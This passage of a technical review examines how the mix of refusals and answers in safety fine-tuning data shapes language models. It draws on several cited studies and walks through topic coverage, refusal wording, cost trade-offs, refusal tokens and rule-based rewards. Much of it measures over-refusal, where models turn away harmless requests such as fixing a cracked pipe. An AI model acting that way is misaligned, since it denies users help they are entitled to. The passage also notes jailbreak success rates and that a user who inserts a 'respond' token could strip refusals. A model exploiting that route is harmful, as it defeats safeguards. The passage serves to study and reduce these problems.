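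*DataRx* gives a stronger reason to worry about losing hard prompts. For each of three models, it split harmful prompts from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely. It paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two training sets differed only in their prompts. Training on the prompts answered unsafely consistently led to fewer successful attacks than training on those already refused.

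A model may struggle to write acceptable refusals for the same prompts it answers unsafely. If so, regenerating responses with the target model and discarding its failures would lose some of the most useful examples. Neither *DataRx* nor López-Ávila and colleagues tested this link directly.

The selection method in *DataRx* builds on the same idea. For each harmful prompt, it compares the model's internal activity on the refusal in the dataset with its activity on the model's own response, and keeps the examples with the largest gap. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with this and other methods, averaged over seven fine-tuning tasks, always with one safety example per 100 task examples. The first number in each pair is for safety examples from BeaverTails and the second is for those from Aegis.

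| Safety examples | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Random | 59.2 / 7.5 | 50.1 / 13.8 | 88.3 / 37.8 |
| Refusals of harmful requests, balanced by topic | 27.9 / 6.0 | 22.7 / 5.7 | 71.7 / 32.9 |
| Largest gap from the model's own response | 13.7 / 4.3 | 12.3 / 4.6 | 62.4 / 30.0 |
| Longest responses | 50.2 / 53.7 | 56.7 / 57.3 | 86.4 / 83.1 |
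| Responses rewritten by the target model | 21.5 / 12.2 | 35.4 / 20.7 | 82.2 / 39.9 |

The proportion of safety data was the same in every row except the first, but the attack rate for Llama-3 ranged from 4.3% to 59.2%. Pham and colleagues' method (third row) beat random selection in all six comparisons. The gap method did better still, although it doesn't balance topics. Narrow topic coverage may explain some of the failures with Aegis, as *DataRx* suggests, but covering the model's weaknesses seems to matter at least as much.

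Most of these figures measure only resistance to attacks. In a separate test on GSM8K, *DataRx* found that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues found the same side effect when they selected the jailbreaks most likely to fool a model, so keeping the hardest harmful prompts may also require more harmless prompts that resemble them.

### How a surface feature can replace the policy

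When a model starts to respond, its only input is the prompt. If short prompts in the training data are mostly paired with refusals, the model can learn to refuse short prompts. As it writes, its input also includes what it has written so far, so if a certain opening nearly always leads to a refusal in the data, the model is likely to refuse whenever it starts that way.

Suppose a dataset has 200 harmful prompts with refusals and 200 harmless ones with answers, and half of the prompts in each group are short. Prompt length then does not predict refusal.

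The developer dislikes the wording of the refusals and regenerates them, but gets acceptable refusals for only 95 short prompts and 25 long ones. The developer then restores the even ratio by deleting the 80 harmless prompts with the least detail, all of which are short.

| Dataset | Short, refused | Long, refused | Short, answered | Long, answered | Correct if the rule is "refuse short prompts" |
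|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After | 95 | 25 | 20 | 100 | 81% |

Refusals make up half of the data before and after, and every remaining example follows the intended policy. But a model that based its decisions only on prompt length would now refuse 83% of short prompts and 20% of long ones, whether they were harmful or not. A capable model can still learn the real policy from this data, but it may rely on length instead, because length is easier to learn and predicts the right response in most examples.

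The source of a response can cause a similar problem. If people wrote all the refusals and another model writes all the replacement answers, that model's habits, which might include opening with "Certainly" or using numbered lists, become signs of an answer. The trained model could then associate numbered lists with compliance and become more likely to answer a harmful request that asks for one. This risk is inferred from the mechanism rather than measured.

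*Refuse without Refusal* provides direct evidence that models can learn such cues from very few examples. Its keyword experiment covered five words and four models, using only about 51 refusal statements per word. Each test had only 50 prompts, but in all 20 cases the model answered fewer harmless prompts containing the chosen word than a model trained without any refusal statements. For "steal", the share that Mistral-7B answered fell from 68% to 40%.

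### Changing the wording of refusals

The main experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* changed the responses while keeping the prompts and the share of safety data fixed. The researchers combined 1,024 general instructions with 256 harmful prompts, then used a large language model to rewrite the 256 responses in three ways:

- The statement-only version contains a short refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
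- The reason-only version explains what is wrong with the request but has no apology or explicit refusal.
- The combined version gives the refusal statement, followed by the reason.

None of the versions is meant to help with the harmful request, so the behaviour category stays the same. A developer who counted refusals by searching for stock phrases would wrongly conclude that the reason-only data had almost none.

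The researchers fine-tuned four base models on each version. The table shows the percentage of harmless-looking prompts that the models answered on XSTest and OKTest, a similar benchmark. Partial refusals and overly cautious replies don't count as answers.

| Model | Statement only | Reason only | Statement and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 / 44 | 71 / 60 | 39 / 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 56 / 53 | 75 / 77 | 49 / 55 |
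| Gemma-2-9B | 50 / 56 | 68 / 69 | 44 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 / 51 | 65 / 76 | 37 / 55 |

Training on reasons alone gave the best result for every model on both tests. It made little difference to safety on one set of plainly harmful requests. On another set, MaliciousInstruct, the reason-only models complied with 3% to 6% of requests, compared with 0% to 3% for the others. The reason-only figure was 0% to 2% with a second automatic judge, so the increase is small and may partly reflect how the first judge classified the responses. The reason-only models were about as resistant to jailbreaks as the models trained on the combined version.

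Length does not explain the benefit. The reason-only responses averaged 361 characters and the statement-only ones 89, so the researchers trained more models on only the first sentence of each reason, which averaged 98 characters. These models still answered 64% to 78% of the harmless-looking prompts, far more than the statement-only models.

The position of the refusal statement matters more. Llama answered 39% of the XSTest prompts with the statement at the start of the response, 58% with it in the middle, and 60% with it at the end. This fits the earlier point that the first few tokens largely determine whether a response becomes a refusal.

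Fine-tuning can apparently teach a model to treat even a polite opening that contains no refusal as a cue to discourage the user. When the researchers added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reason-only response, the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and told them to call a plumber. The version without the prefix explained how to use epoxy putty.

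Varying the refusal statement only partly solved the problem. With 15 different statements instead of the original near-standard ones, Llama answered 55% of the XSTest prompts, up from 39% but below the 71% for reasons alone. Gemma did not improve, and Mistral's compliance with harmful requests rose from about 0–1% to about 10%. Mu and colleagues used OpenAI's hand-written list of about 50 refusals to repair their preference data. That list is more varied than the 15 statements, but these results suggest that varied wording alone may not prevent the problem.

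Specific reasons worked better than generic ones. When the response named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, Llama answered 80% of the XSTest prompts. When it mentioned only "this kind of behaviour", Llama answered 66%. Harmful compliance was slightly higher with specific reasons, at 4% to 5%, than with generic ones, at 2% to 3%. All four models showed the same benefit on harmless-looking prompts.

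The researchers also examined which parts of a prompt most affected Llama's uncertainty about its first word. They replaced one token at a time with a neutral value and inspected the results by hand. The model trained only on reasons was most sensitive to meaningful content in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts, compared with only 7 for the model trained on refusal statements and reasons. In 48 of the latter model's other prompts, the most influential token was a risky-sounding word. These judgments are somewhat subjective, but the large gap supports the explanation that refusal statements encourage models to react to surface features.

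### Wording changes the effect of the ratio

The researchers repeated the comparison with up to 2,048 safety examples. If the 1,024 general instructions stayed the same, the safety share rose from 20% to 67%. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, again as the percentage of harmless-looking prompts answered on XSTest and OKTest.

| Safety examples | Safety share | Statement only | Reason only | Statement and reason |
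|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48 / 44 | 71 / 60 | 39 / 41 |
| 512 | 33% | 32 / 32 | 75 / 68 | 37 / 37 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24 / 26 | 71 / 64 | 36 / 36 |
| 2,048 | 67% | 16 / 20 | 70 / 62 | 35 / 33 |

Adding more safety data made Llama much worse at recognising harmless prompts when the responses were bare refusal statements, but made almost no difference when they gave only reasons. The other models were less stable. For example, Qwen's reason-only score on XSTest fell from 65% to 54%. Because the effect depended so heavily on the wording, a developer could not have predicted any of these results from the share of safety examples alone.

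Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, also blame repetitive refusals for over-refusal. They measured repetition in several public datasets with token entropy,

$$H_1=-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of all tokens in the responses that are token $w$. Entropy is low when a few tokens make up much of the text. The safety responses scored 9.18 and the general instruction responses 12.05. If these figures are in bits, as their size suggests, they correspond to using about 580 tokens equally often and about 4,200 tokens equally often. The share of two-token sequences that were distinct was 0.048 in the safety responses and 0.205 in the general ones.

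Those safety figures come from WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of the three safety datasets compared. WildGuardMix scored 11.11 and 0.152, and the safety part of the Tülu 3 instruction data scored 10.05 and 0.103. All three were more repetitive than the general data, but the difference was typically smaller than it was for WildJailbreak.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples at a time from the Tülu 3 data, with different shares of safety examples. They report these false refusal rates on XSTest:

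| Safety share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 63% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 84% | 86% | 82% | 81% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

The rise they highlight, from 63% to 84%, occurs as the safety share increases from 0% to 40%. About half of that rise occurs by a safety share of 10%. The rate falls between shares of 50% and 70%, then rises again.

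The starting point of 63% is surprisingly high, because a model trained on no safety examples would not normally refuse that many harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues measured 1.3% after training on ordinary conversations, though with a different model and test. The caption for these results describes the measure as the "precision of rejecting benign prompts", which may not mean the same thing as the benign refusal rate. The trend is therefore more informative than the individual percentages.

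This experiment also can't separate the effect of repeated wording from that of the amount of safety data, because each increase in the safety share added both refusals and repeated wording. *Refuse without Refusal* is better evidence on this point because it changed the wording while holding the prompts and the safety share fixed.

### Changing who writes the answers

López-Ávila and colleagues compared two sources of answers for their general benign prompts. One version used responses from SafeChain, a public dataset, which another model had written. The other used nearly the same prompts, but the target model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the responses, and the researchers kept only those that WildGuard classified as non-refusals.

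Using the target model's own responses reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% when the refusal data came from single attempts, and from 25.2% to 4.4% when Graft had repaired the refusal data. Unsafe responses increased modestly. The largest difference between random seeds on this test was 8 points, only slightly less than the 10-point fall, but the 20.8-point fall is much harder to attribute to chance.

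The comparison changed both the source of the responses and whether anyone verified them. A separate comparison tested verification alone on benign prompts near the political boundary, where the target model had already written the responses. Verification brought no significant further improvement there. This suggests that the source mattered more, but the prompts were different and the external answers may have contained more hidden refusals.

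The result also isn't clear evidence that the model picked up another model's style. For benign prompts, López-Ávila and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour instead of training it to copy the responses. The penalty on the first response token depends only on the prompt, so it was the same whichever source the responses came from. The sources differed in the later tokens and possibly in response length.

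*DataRx* shows that responses rewritten by the target model are not always better training data than the originals. Attacks succeeded less often when the target model rewrote the responses in BeaverTails, a noisy dataset, but more often for all three models when it rewrote those in Aegis. These figures don't measure over-refusal, but a developer who regenerates responses should still compare the new ones with the old.

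### Checking the data before training

A developer can catch many of these problems by comparing the dataset before and after rebalancing. The simplest comparison counts prompts by topic, length and source within each stratum. Counting only how many topics remain can be misleading, so it helps to calculate the effective number of topics as well:

$$N_{\text{topics}}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_k s_k\ln s_k\right),$$

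where $s_k$ is the share of prompts on topic $k$. If 300 refusals are spread evenly over six topics, the result is 6. If the 37 that survive are split 28, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, all six topics are still present, but the result is only about 2.5.

Topic labels can miss variety within a topic. The developer can use a sentence-embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, to find the most similar surviving prompt for each deleted one, and then consider restoring deleted prompts that have no close match. This requires keeping the deleted examples. López-Ávila and colleagues did not save the prompts dropped from their first single-attempt dataset, so its failure rate is unknown. The 19.88% figure comes from a later version.

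Repetition is easiest to see in the responses alone, since varied prompts can hide it. When Liu and colleagues included the prompts, the share of distinct two-token sequences in the Tülu safety data rose from 0.103 to 0.218.

To look for new surface features, the developer can train a simple classifier to predict each example's behaviour category from one feature at a time:

- the length of the prompt or response
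- the first few words of the response
- the source of the prompt or response

The classifier should be tested on examples it did not train on and scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category. In a stratum with 5% refusals, always guessing "answer" gets 95% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. In the example with short and long prompts, balanced accuracy would rise from 50% to 81% after rebalancing, a clear sign that length had become a cue.

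The score is noisy for small categories. With only 37 refusals, chance can easily move it by about 8 points. Opening words will often identify refusals in any dataset, so an increase after rebalancing is more worrying than a high score by itself. Prompt length and response source usually should not predict the category within a stratum.

If a response's source predicts its category, the developer can have the same model rewrite some of the responses that were already in the right category. For example, a model that turns 250 refusals into answers could also rephrase a sample of the existing answers and the remaining refusals, so that its style appears in both categories.

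None of the experiments above shows what classifier score is high enough to harm a trained model. The developer still has to test whether the model responds to the cue after training, for instance by comparing refusal rates on harmless prompts that differ only in length or in one suspicious word.

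## When does rebalancing overshoot, and how should a target be chosen?

Rebalancing overshoots when it fixes one error and makes the opposite error worse than the developer can accept. A model trained to refuse more may turn away harmless requests, and one trained to refuse less may help with harmful ones. Similarly, some models trained against sycophancy rejected users' correct suggestions. To recognise overshoot, the developer has to decide beforehand how much of each error is tolerable.

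### Overshoot toward caution

The strongest refusal training by López-Ávila and colleagues overshot. It raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of political manipulation from 9.5% to 84.8%, but also raised its refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%. The training data contained 40,401 refusals and no harmless prompts. After four epochs, the model's average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks of harmful requests had also fallen from 26.3% to 0.1%, so it seemed much safer on topics outside the training data.

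The 0.1% is weak evidence that the model can recognise harm, because it also refused most of the safe prompts. The result came from one run, but two runs with different seeds averaged 70% on XSTest after 12 epochs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A model can be made generally safe without this much over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues cite the published results of ThinkSafe, a similar method that trains the same model on general harmful prompts. The resulting model averages 5.6% unsafe responses across the same three benchmarks and refuses only 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. The test settings may have differed, but the gap in over-refusal is very large.

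### Overshoot toward compliance

Adding harmless prompts to the training data can move a model back the other way. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-8B after 12 epochs, averaged over two seeds, with the untrained model for comparison.

| Training data | Refusal of political manipulation | Refusal of harmless political prompts near the boundary | Refusal of safe XSTest prompts | Unsafe responses on general benchmarks |
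|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | – | 2.0 | 26.3 |
| Refusals only | 83.6 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Refusals and 4,954 general harmless prompts | 76.0 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 20.6 |
| Refusals, 5,000 general harmless prompts and 4,986 harmless political ones | 74.8 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 19.0 |

With harmless prompts in the data, the model still refused about three-quarters of the requests for political manipulation, but most of the general safety gain disappeared. The unsafe-response rate was 19% to 21%, not far below the untrained model's 26.3%. Much of the earlier gain probably came from indiscriminate refusal. The comparison is imperfect because the refusal-only runs also used a larger set of refusals, built with repeated attempts.

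This is overshoot for a developer who was relying on the 0.2%, but a good result for one who needed only a political boundary.

López-Ávila and colleagues also tried adding their 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, on subjects such as shooting in competitive games, morphine in academic chemistry and liquidating a company's assets. They plotted the results without giving exact figures. Refusals on XSTest fell sharply, but the paper is inconsistent about safety, with the main text describing a fall in unsafe responses and the caption describing a rise from near zero.

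The caption is more plausible, because refusal-only training had left almost no unsafe responses to remove. The unsafe-response rate varied between epochs by an average of 10.5 percentage points in runs with these prompts or with general prompts answered by the target model, compared with about half a point in refusal-only runs.

Adding general harmless prompts to the dangerous-sounding ones lowered over-refusal further but also produced more unsafe responses. The two effects appeared at different stages of training, so the developer should use both error rates to decide when to stop training.

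### Does training against over-refusal weaken safety?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *FalseReject* that rebalancing doesn't have to overshoot. They created about 16,000 prompts that seem harmful but have a safe answer. One language model wrote each prompt and revised it to sound more alarming, while another judged whether it was unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training responses distinguish a request's safe meaning from its unsafe one, answer the safe one in detail and warn about the other.

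They then fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject, and compared these models with ones trained only on general data. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses for the two largest models.

| Test | Qwen-2.5 7B, general data only | Qwen-2.5 7B, with FalseReject | Llama-3 8B, general data only | Llama-3 8B, with FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 99.4 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
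| Sorry-Bench (harmful) | 91.8 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.6 |
| OR-Bench (harmless) | 53.3 | 77.5 | 44.6 | 64.7 |
| FalseReject test (harmless) | 65.5 | 99.2 | 57.4 | 98.8 |

Both models improved on harmless prompts without becoming less safe. Across all five models, safety fell in only two of 20 comparisons, by a point or less. Qwen also resisted jailbreaks slightly better. For example, attacks that added an optimised string of text to the prompt succeeded 45.5% of the time, down from 51.5%.

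FalseReject can also make a model more cautious. When the general data consisted of long worked reasoning, the same two models responded safely to only 17–45% of harmful prompts, depending on the test. Adding FalseReject examples with reasoning raised this to 97–100%.

The scoring makes these results look somewhat better than they are. For both harmful and harmless prompts, Zhang and colleagues accepted "safe partial compliance", a reply that engages with the request but avoids harmful content. A model that replied this way to everything would score 100% on every test, and training on the FalseReject responses teaches models a similar style. The training clearly reduced outright refusals, but it may have replaced some of them with heavily hedged answers.

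The tests weren't fully independent of the training data either. The FalseReject test prompts came from the same generation process as the training prompts, which may explain why the gains were larger on that test than on OR-Bench. That process also drew people, objects and concepts from several existing datasets, including OR-Bench and Sorry-Bench.

### What each error costs

A developer can choose between operating points by comparing the costs of the two errors. Let $q$ be the share of users' prompts that are harmful, $c_b$ the cost of refusing a harmless prompt and $c_h$ the cost of failing to refuse a harmful one. The expected cost per prompt is

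$$C=(1-q)\,B\,c_b+q\,(1-H)\,c_h.$$

The first term is the harm from wrongful refusals, and the second is the harm from missed refusals. The developer doesn't need to assign a monetary value to either, because only their ratio affects the choice.

Zbib and colleagues found that ALLaM wrongly refused 28.1% of harmless prompts and correctly refused 94.7% of harmful ones after training on 70% benign examples and 30% refusals. After training on a 95/5 mixture, the rates were 17.7% and 92.4%. If 1% of 100,000 prompts are harmful, the 95/5 version wrongly refuses 10,296 fewer of the 99,000 harmless prompts but fails to refuse 23 more of the 1,000 harmful ones. It is the better choice unless a missed refusal is more than about 448 times as bad as a wrongful one.

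In general, if the more cautious version is at $B_1/H_1$ and the other is at $B_2/H_2$, they cost the same when

$$\frac{c_h}{c_b}=\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{B_1-B_2}{H_1-H_2}.$$

The break-even ratio depends heavily on $q$. For the two ALLaM versions, it is about 4,500 if 0.1% of prompts are harmful, 41 if 10% are, and 4.5 if half are. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does, so a developer who picks the model with the fewest errors on a test set will often pick one that is too cautious.

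The break-even ratio of 448 is also imprecise, because it depends on a 2.3-point difference in $H$ measured on 1,254 harmful prompts. If the two measurements are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.9 points, which gives a range of about 240 to 2,700 for the ratio. But the developer often needs to know only whether the real cost ratio is far above or far below that range.

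A missed refusal isn't always a harmful answer, so $c_h$ should be an average over everything the model does when it fails to refuse. In Zbib and colleagues' audit, only 25 of 44 such responses were harmful. If that share applied to ALLaM and the other responses were harmless, a harmful answer would have to be about 790 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for the 70/30 version to be the better choice. But nine of the audit's other 19 responses were partial refusals, and some of those could still reveal something dangerous.

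The harm from each kind of error also varies between strata. Failing to refuse a request for an insulting poem does much less harm than failing to refuse one for a working weapon, and refusing to answer an urgent medical question does more harm than refusing to tell a joke. The developer can calculate the harm for each stratum and add up the results, weighted by how common each stratum is in real use.

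### Choosing a minimum refusal rate

Many developers can't put a number on $c_h$, but they can set a minimum for $H$ and choose the model with the lowest $B$ among those that meet it. Zbib and colleagues used this rule with a minimum of 90% to pick their best runs, and also tried 85% and 95%. The table shows how much the 95% minimum raised the lowest available $B$.

| Model | Lowest $B$ with $H$ at least 90% | Lowest $B$ with $H$ at least 95% | Increase in points |
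|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 16.5% | 39.9% | 23.4 |
| Llama | 22.0% | 31.2% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 18.6% | 27.3% | 8.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6% | 30.4% | 7.8 |
| Fanar | 14.0% | none | – |

Raising the minimum from 90% to 95% increased benign refusals by 7.8 to 23.4 points for four models, and no tested version of Fanar met the 95% minimum. Raising the minimum from 85% to 90% added far fewer benign refusals and changed the choice only for Fanar, whose lowest $B$ rose from 9.4% to 14.0%.

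ALLaM's 23.4-point increase is partly an effect of the strict cutoff. The run that met the 95% minimum was an early checkpoint at 39.9/98.2. Another run, on a 90/10 mixture, was at 24.3/94.8 and missed the minimum by three of the 1,254 harmful prompts. A developer who followed the rule literally would accept over 15 points more benign refusals because of those three prompts. Looking at the runs on both sides of a cutoff before choosing is much better.

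Setting a minimum refusal rate for harmful prompts implies a judgment about how much worse a missed refusal is than a wrongful one, even if the developer never calculates it. For Llama, raising the minimum from 90% to 95% increased refusals of harmful prompts from 92.8% to 95.3%, but it also increased refusals of harmless prompts from 22.0% to 31.2%. If 1% of prompts are harmful, that is worthwhile only if a missed refusal is more than about 364 times as bad as a wrongful one. A developer who finds that ratio absurd should lower the minimum.

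### Correcting for labelling errors

A target is only as accurate as the labels used to check it. Suppose a classifier labels 8% of the replies in a stratum as refusals. Its sensitivity, $s$, is 0.90, meaning that it catches 90% of real refusals. Its specificity, $r$, is 0.95, meaning that it correctly labels 95% of the other replies. If the true refusal share is $t$, the observed share is

$$o=s\,t+(1-r)(1-t).$$

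The first part is the real refusals that the classifier catches, and the second is the other replies that it mistakes for refusals. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\frac{o+r-1}{s+r-1}=\frac{0.08+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1}\approx 3.5\%.$$

Of 1,000 replies, about 35 are refusals, and the classifier catches about 32 of them. It also mislabels about 48 of the other 965 as refusals, so most of the 80 replies it flags are not refusals.

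This can make a developer change the data in the wrong direction. If the target is 5%, the observed 8% looks too high, although the true share is already too low. Deleting some of the labelled refusals at random would remove more answers than refusals. If the developer kept converting real refusals into answers until the observed share fell to 5%, none would be left. A true share of 5% would appear as about 9.3% with this classifier, so the observed share to aim for is 9.3%.

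The correction needs a good estimate of specificity when refusals are rare. An estimate of 0.95 from 200 hand-checked non-refusals has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the corrected refusal share could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1,800 non-refusals, so for a small stratum it may be easier to label everything by hand.

Each kind of prompt may need its own correction for judge error. In Zbib and colleagues' audit, the automatic judge gave 16.7/82.0 and human labels gave 23.3/76.7. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity on harmful and harmless prompts would narrow the gap between $B$ and $H$. This judge widened it from 53.4 points to 65.3, so its error rates must have differed between the two kinds of prompt.

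### The working loop

Since nobody can reliably calculate the right data ratio in advance, the developer has to find it by repeated training and testing:

1. Measure the current model's error rates in each stratum, using prompts like those it will receive in use.
2. Set a target for each stratum based on the costs of the two errors.
3. Change the data by deletion, weighting or regeneration, and check that the change hasn't removed important prompts or added new cues.
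4. Retrain with the same settings and amount of training as before.
5. Test both error rates on held-out prompts, using several random seeds.
6. Stop when every stratum meets its target across the seeds. Also stop if further changes make less difference than the choice of seed, or if they improve one error only by making the other unacceptable.

Zbib and colleagues recommend a similar procedure and also suggest checking the chosen model with more than one judge.

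If the model misses its target, the size of the miss doesn't tell the developer how much to change the data. In the ratio sweeps, cutting the share of refusals in the data by five-sixths lowered most models' benign refusal rates by only about a quarter to a third. A safer method is to find one ratio that produces too many refusals and another that produces too few, then try ratios between them.

Several seeds are necessary when a model is close to its limit, as Fanar was when one of its three repeats fell just short of 90%. A developer who trained it only once could easily have been wrong about whether it passed reliably.

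The final test also needs prompts that played no part in choosing the model. If a developer tries 20 ratios and keeps the one with the best score, some of that score will be luck. Zbib and colleagues kept their test prompts out of training, but they used the results on those prompts to choose their best runs. The reported operating points may therefore be slightly optimistic, although repeating the chosen runs with new seeds reduces this concern.

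A model can also meet its target on one kind of text and miss it badly on another. Zbib and colleagues tested their chosen models on prompts rewritten in Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. These models had refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts in the main test, but only between 34.8% and 88.6% in Arabizi. Llama came closest to 90%, but it also refused 57.1% of the harmless prompts. The Arabizi prompts were synthetic and some were unnatural, so the exact rates may differ for real users. The drop is still large enough that a developer should test every script and dialect users are likely to write in.

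### Refusal tokens

Each turn of this loop requires another training run. The refusal tokens of Jain and colleagues avoid this, and they can also control each category of refusal separately:

1. Fine-tune the model on refusals that each start with a token for their category, and on answers that start with a "respond" token.
2. For each new prompt, find the refusal token to which the model gives the highest probability.
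3. If the developer has set a threshold for that category and the probability is above it, force the model to start with that token.
4. Otherwise, let the model choose its first token as usual, then write the rest of the response.

Suppose the model gives the "respond" token a probability of 0.75 and the refusal token for incomplete requests a probability of 0.15. It would normally answer. With a threshold of 0.1 for incomplete requests, it starts with that refusal token instead and will probably reply that it needs more information. Lowering the threshold for a type of refusal produces more refusals of that type.

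Jain and colleagues lowered the thresholds to 0.1 for requests that treat the model as human and for questions with no definite answer. They also trained a model with one token for all refusals and set its threshold to 0.1. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the models refused. The models should have answered only the prompts in the last column.

| Setting | Treats the model as human | No definite answer | Incomplete | Unsafe | Unsupported | Should be answered |
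|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tokens, no threshold | 85.2 | 85.6 | 88.8 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 11.6 |
| Category tokens, two thresholds at 0.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 89.2 | 11.9 |
| Single token, no threshold | 87.8 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 99.5 | 90.4 | 13.3 |
| Single token, threshold at 0.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 95.0 | 100 | 94.8 | 22.8 |

The category thresholds raised correct refusals by about 5 and 8 points in the two chosen categories. Wrongful refusals rose by only 0.3 points, or about one of the 379 test prompts. The single threshold increased correct refusals in every category, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate thresholds, like separate data ratios, let the developer change the categories that need it and leave the rest alone.

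Finding a threshold takes little compute. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and recorded only which token the model would produce for each prompt, without generating full responses. However, they chose the thresholds using the same prompts as in the final evaluation, so the improvement may be smaller on new prompts.

In principle, the developer could calculate the threshold from the costs. If the token's probability were exactly the chance that a prompt is harmful, refusing would be cheaper whenever

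$$p>\frac{c_b}{c_b+c_h}.$$

If a missed refusal is weighted 448 times as heavily as a wrongful one, the model should refuse whenever the probability that refusal is correct exceeds about 0.2%. Real token probabilities aren't that accurate. They depend on the mix of refusals and answers in the training data, and Jain and colleagues found that refusal rates didn't closely match the probabilities. A developer therefore has to test thresholds, and the data mix still affects which ones work.

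The token also doesn't guarantee the matching behaviour. When a model with one refusal token produced that token, the judge classified 29 of 1,048 responses as answers. When the model produced the "respond" token, the judge classified 46 of 323 responses as refusals. Many of the 29 were replies to requests such as one for the model's opinion on climate change. These replies stated that the model had no opinions, then gave useful information, which seems reasonable.

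Changing one threshold for all refusals can also cause overshoot. When the researchers turned off the single refusal token, full refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 16.4% to 5.6%, but refusals of unsafe ones fell from 90.5% to 63.5%. A user who could insert the "respond" token could cause the same drop deliberately, so the developer has to keep control of that token.

### Separate safety filters

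Another way to avoid retraining is to screen prompts or responses with a separate model. Zbib and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 3, and the results varied widely. It improved both rates for the original Fanar, from 28.8/74.7 to 5.4/82.2. It also lowered $H$ for four of the five fine-tuned models. For Qwen 3B, both rates fell, from 22.6/92.8 to 14.8/82.4.

Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Arabic, so it may work better in other languages. But a filter that helps one model can make another worse, so the developer should measure the model and filter together before and after every change to either.

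### Rule-based rewards

Rule-based rewards act on the behaviour during reinforcement learning instead of relying on examples to show it in the right proportions. Mu and colleagues wrote simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The system multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds the result to the reward model's score:

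$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{reward model}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is usually the probability of one statement and $w_i$ is its weight. The researchers chose the weights using groups of four synthetic responses to each prompt, so that an ideal response would score higher than a flawed or unsafe one. A judgmental refusal can therefore lose reward, whereas a ratio of refusals to answers would count it like any other refusal.

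In a human evaluation, the model trained with these rewards refused 3.0% of the prompts it should have answered and gave unsafe responses 2.7% of the time, compared with 15.3% and 0% for the model trained on human safety labels. Adjusting the grading model's instructions took only 518 hand-labelled responses.

The choice between the two models again depends on how much worse an unsafe response is than a wrongful refusal. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, 4.0% of the rule-based model's responses were unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the human-label model. On harmless XSTest prompts, the rule-based model refused 0.5% and the human-label model refused 4.5%. If 1% of traffic were harmful and users' prompts resembled these tests, the rule-based model would be better unless an unsafe response were more than about 104 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Ordinary harmless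 prompts are easier than those in XSTest, so the real break-even ratio is probably lower.

Rule-based rewards need a precise written policy and a capable grading model. The largest grader judged the statements with 93.6% accuracy on average, compared with 43.8% for the smallest, and smaller graders generally led to more over-refusal. Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts during training still shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal, so developers still have to choose a ratio.
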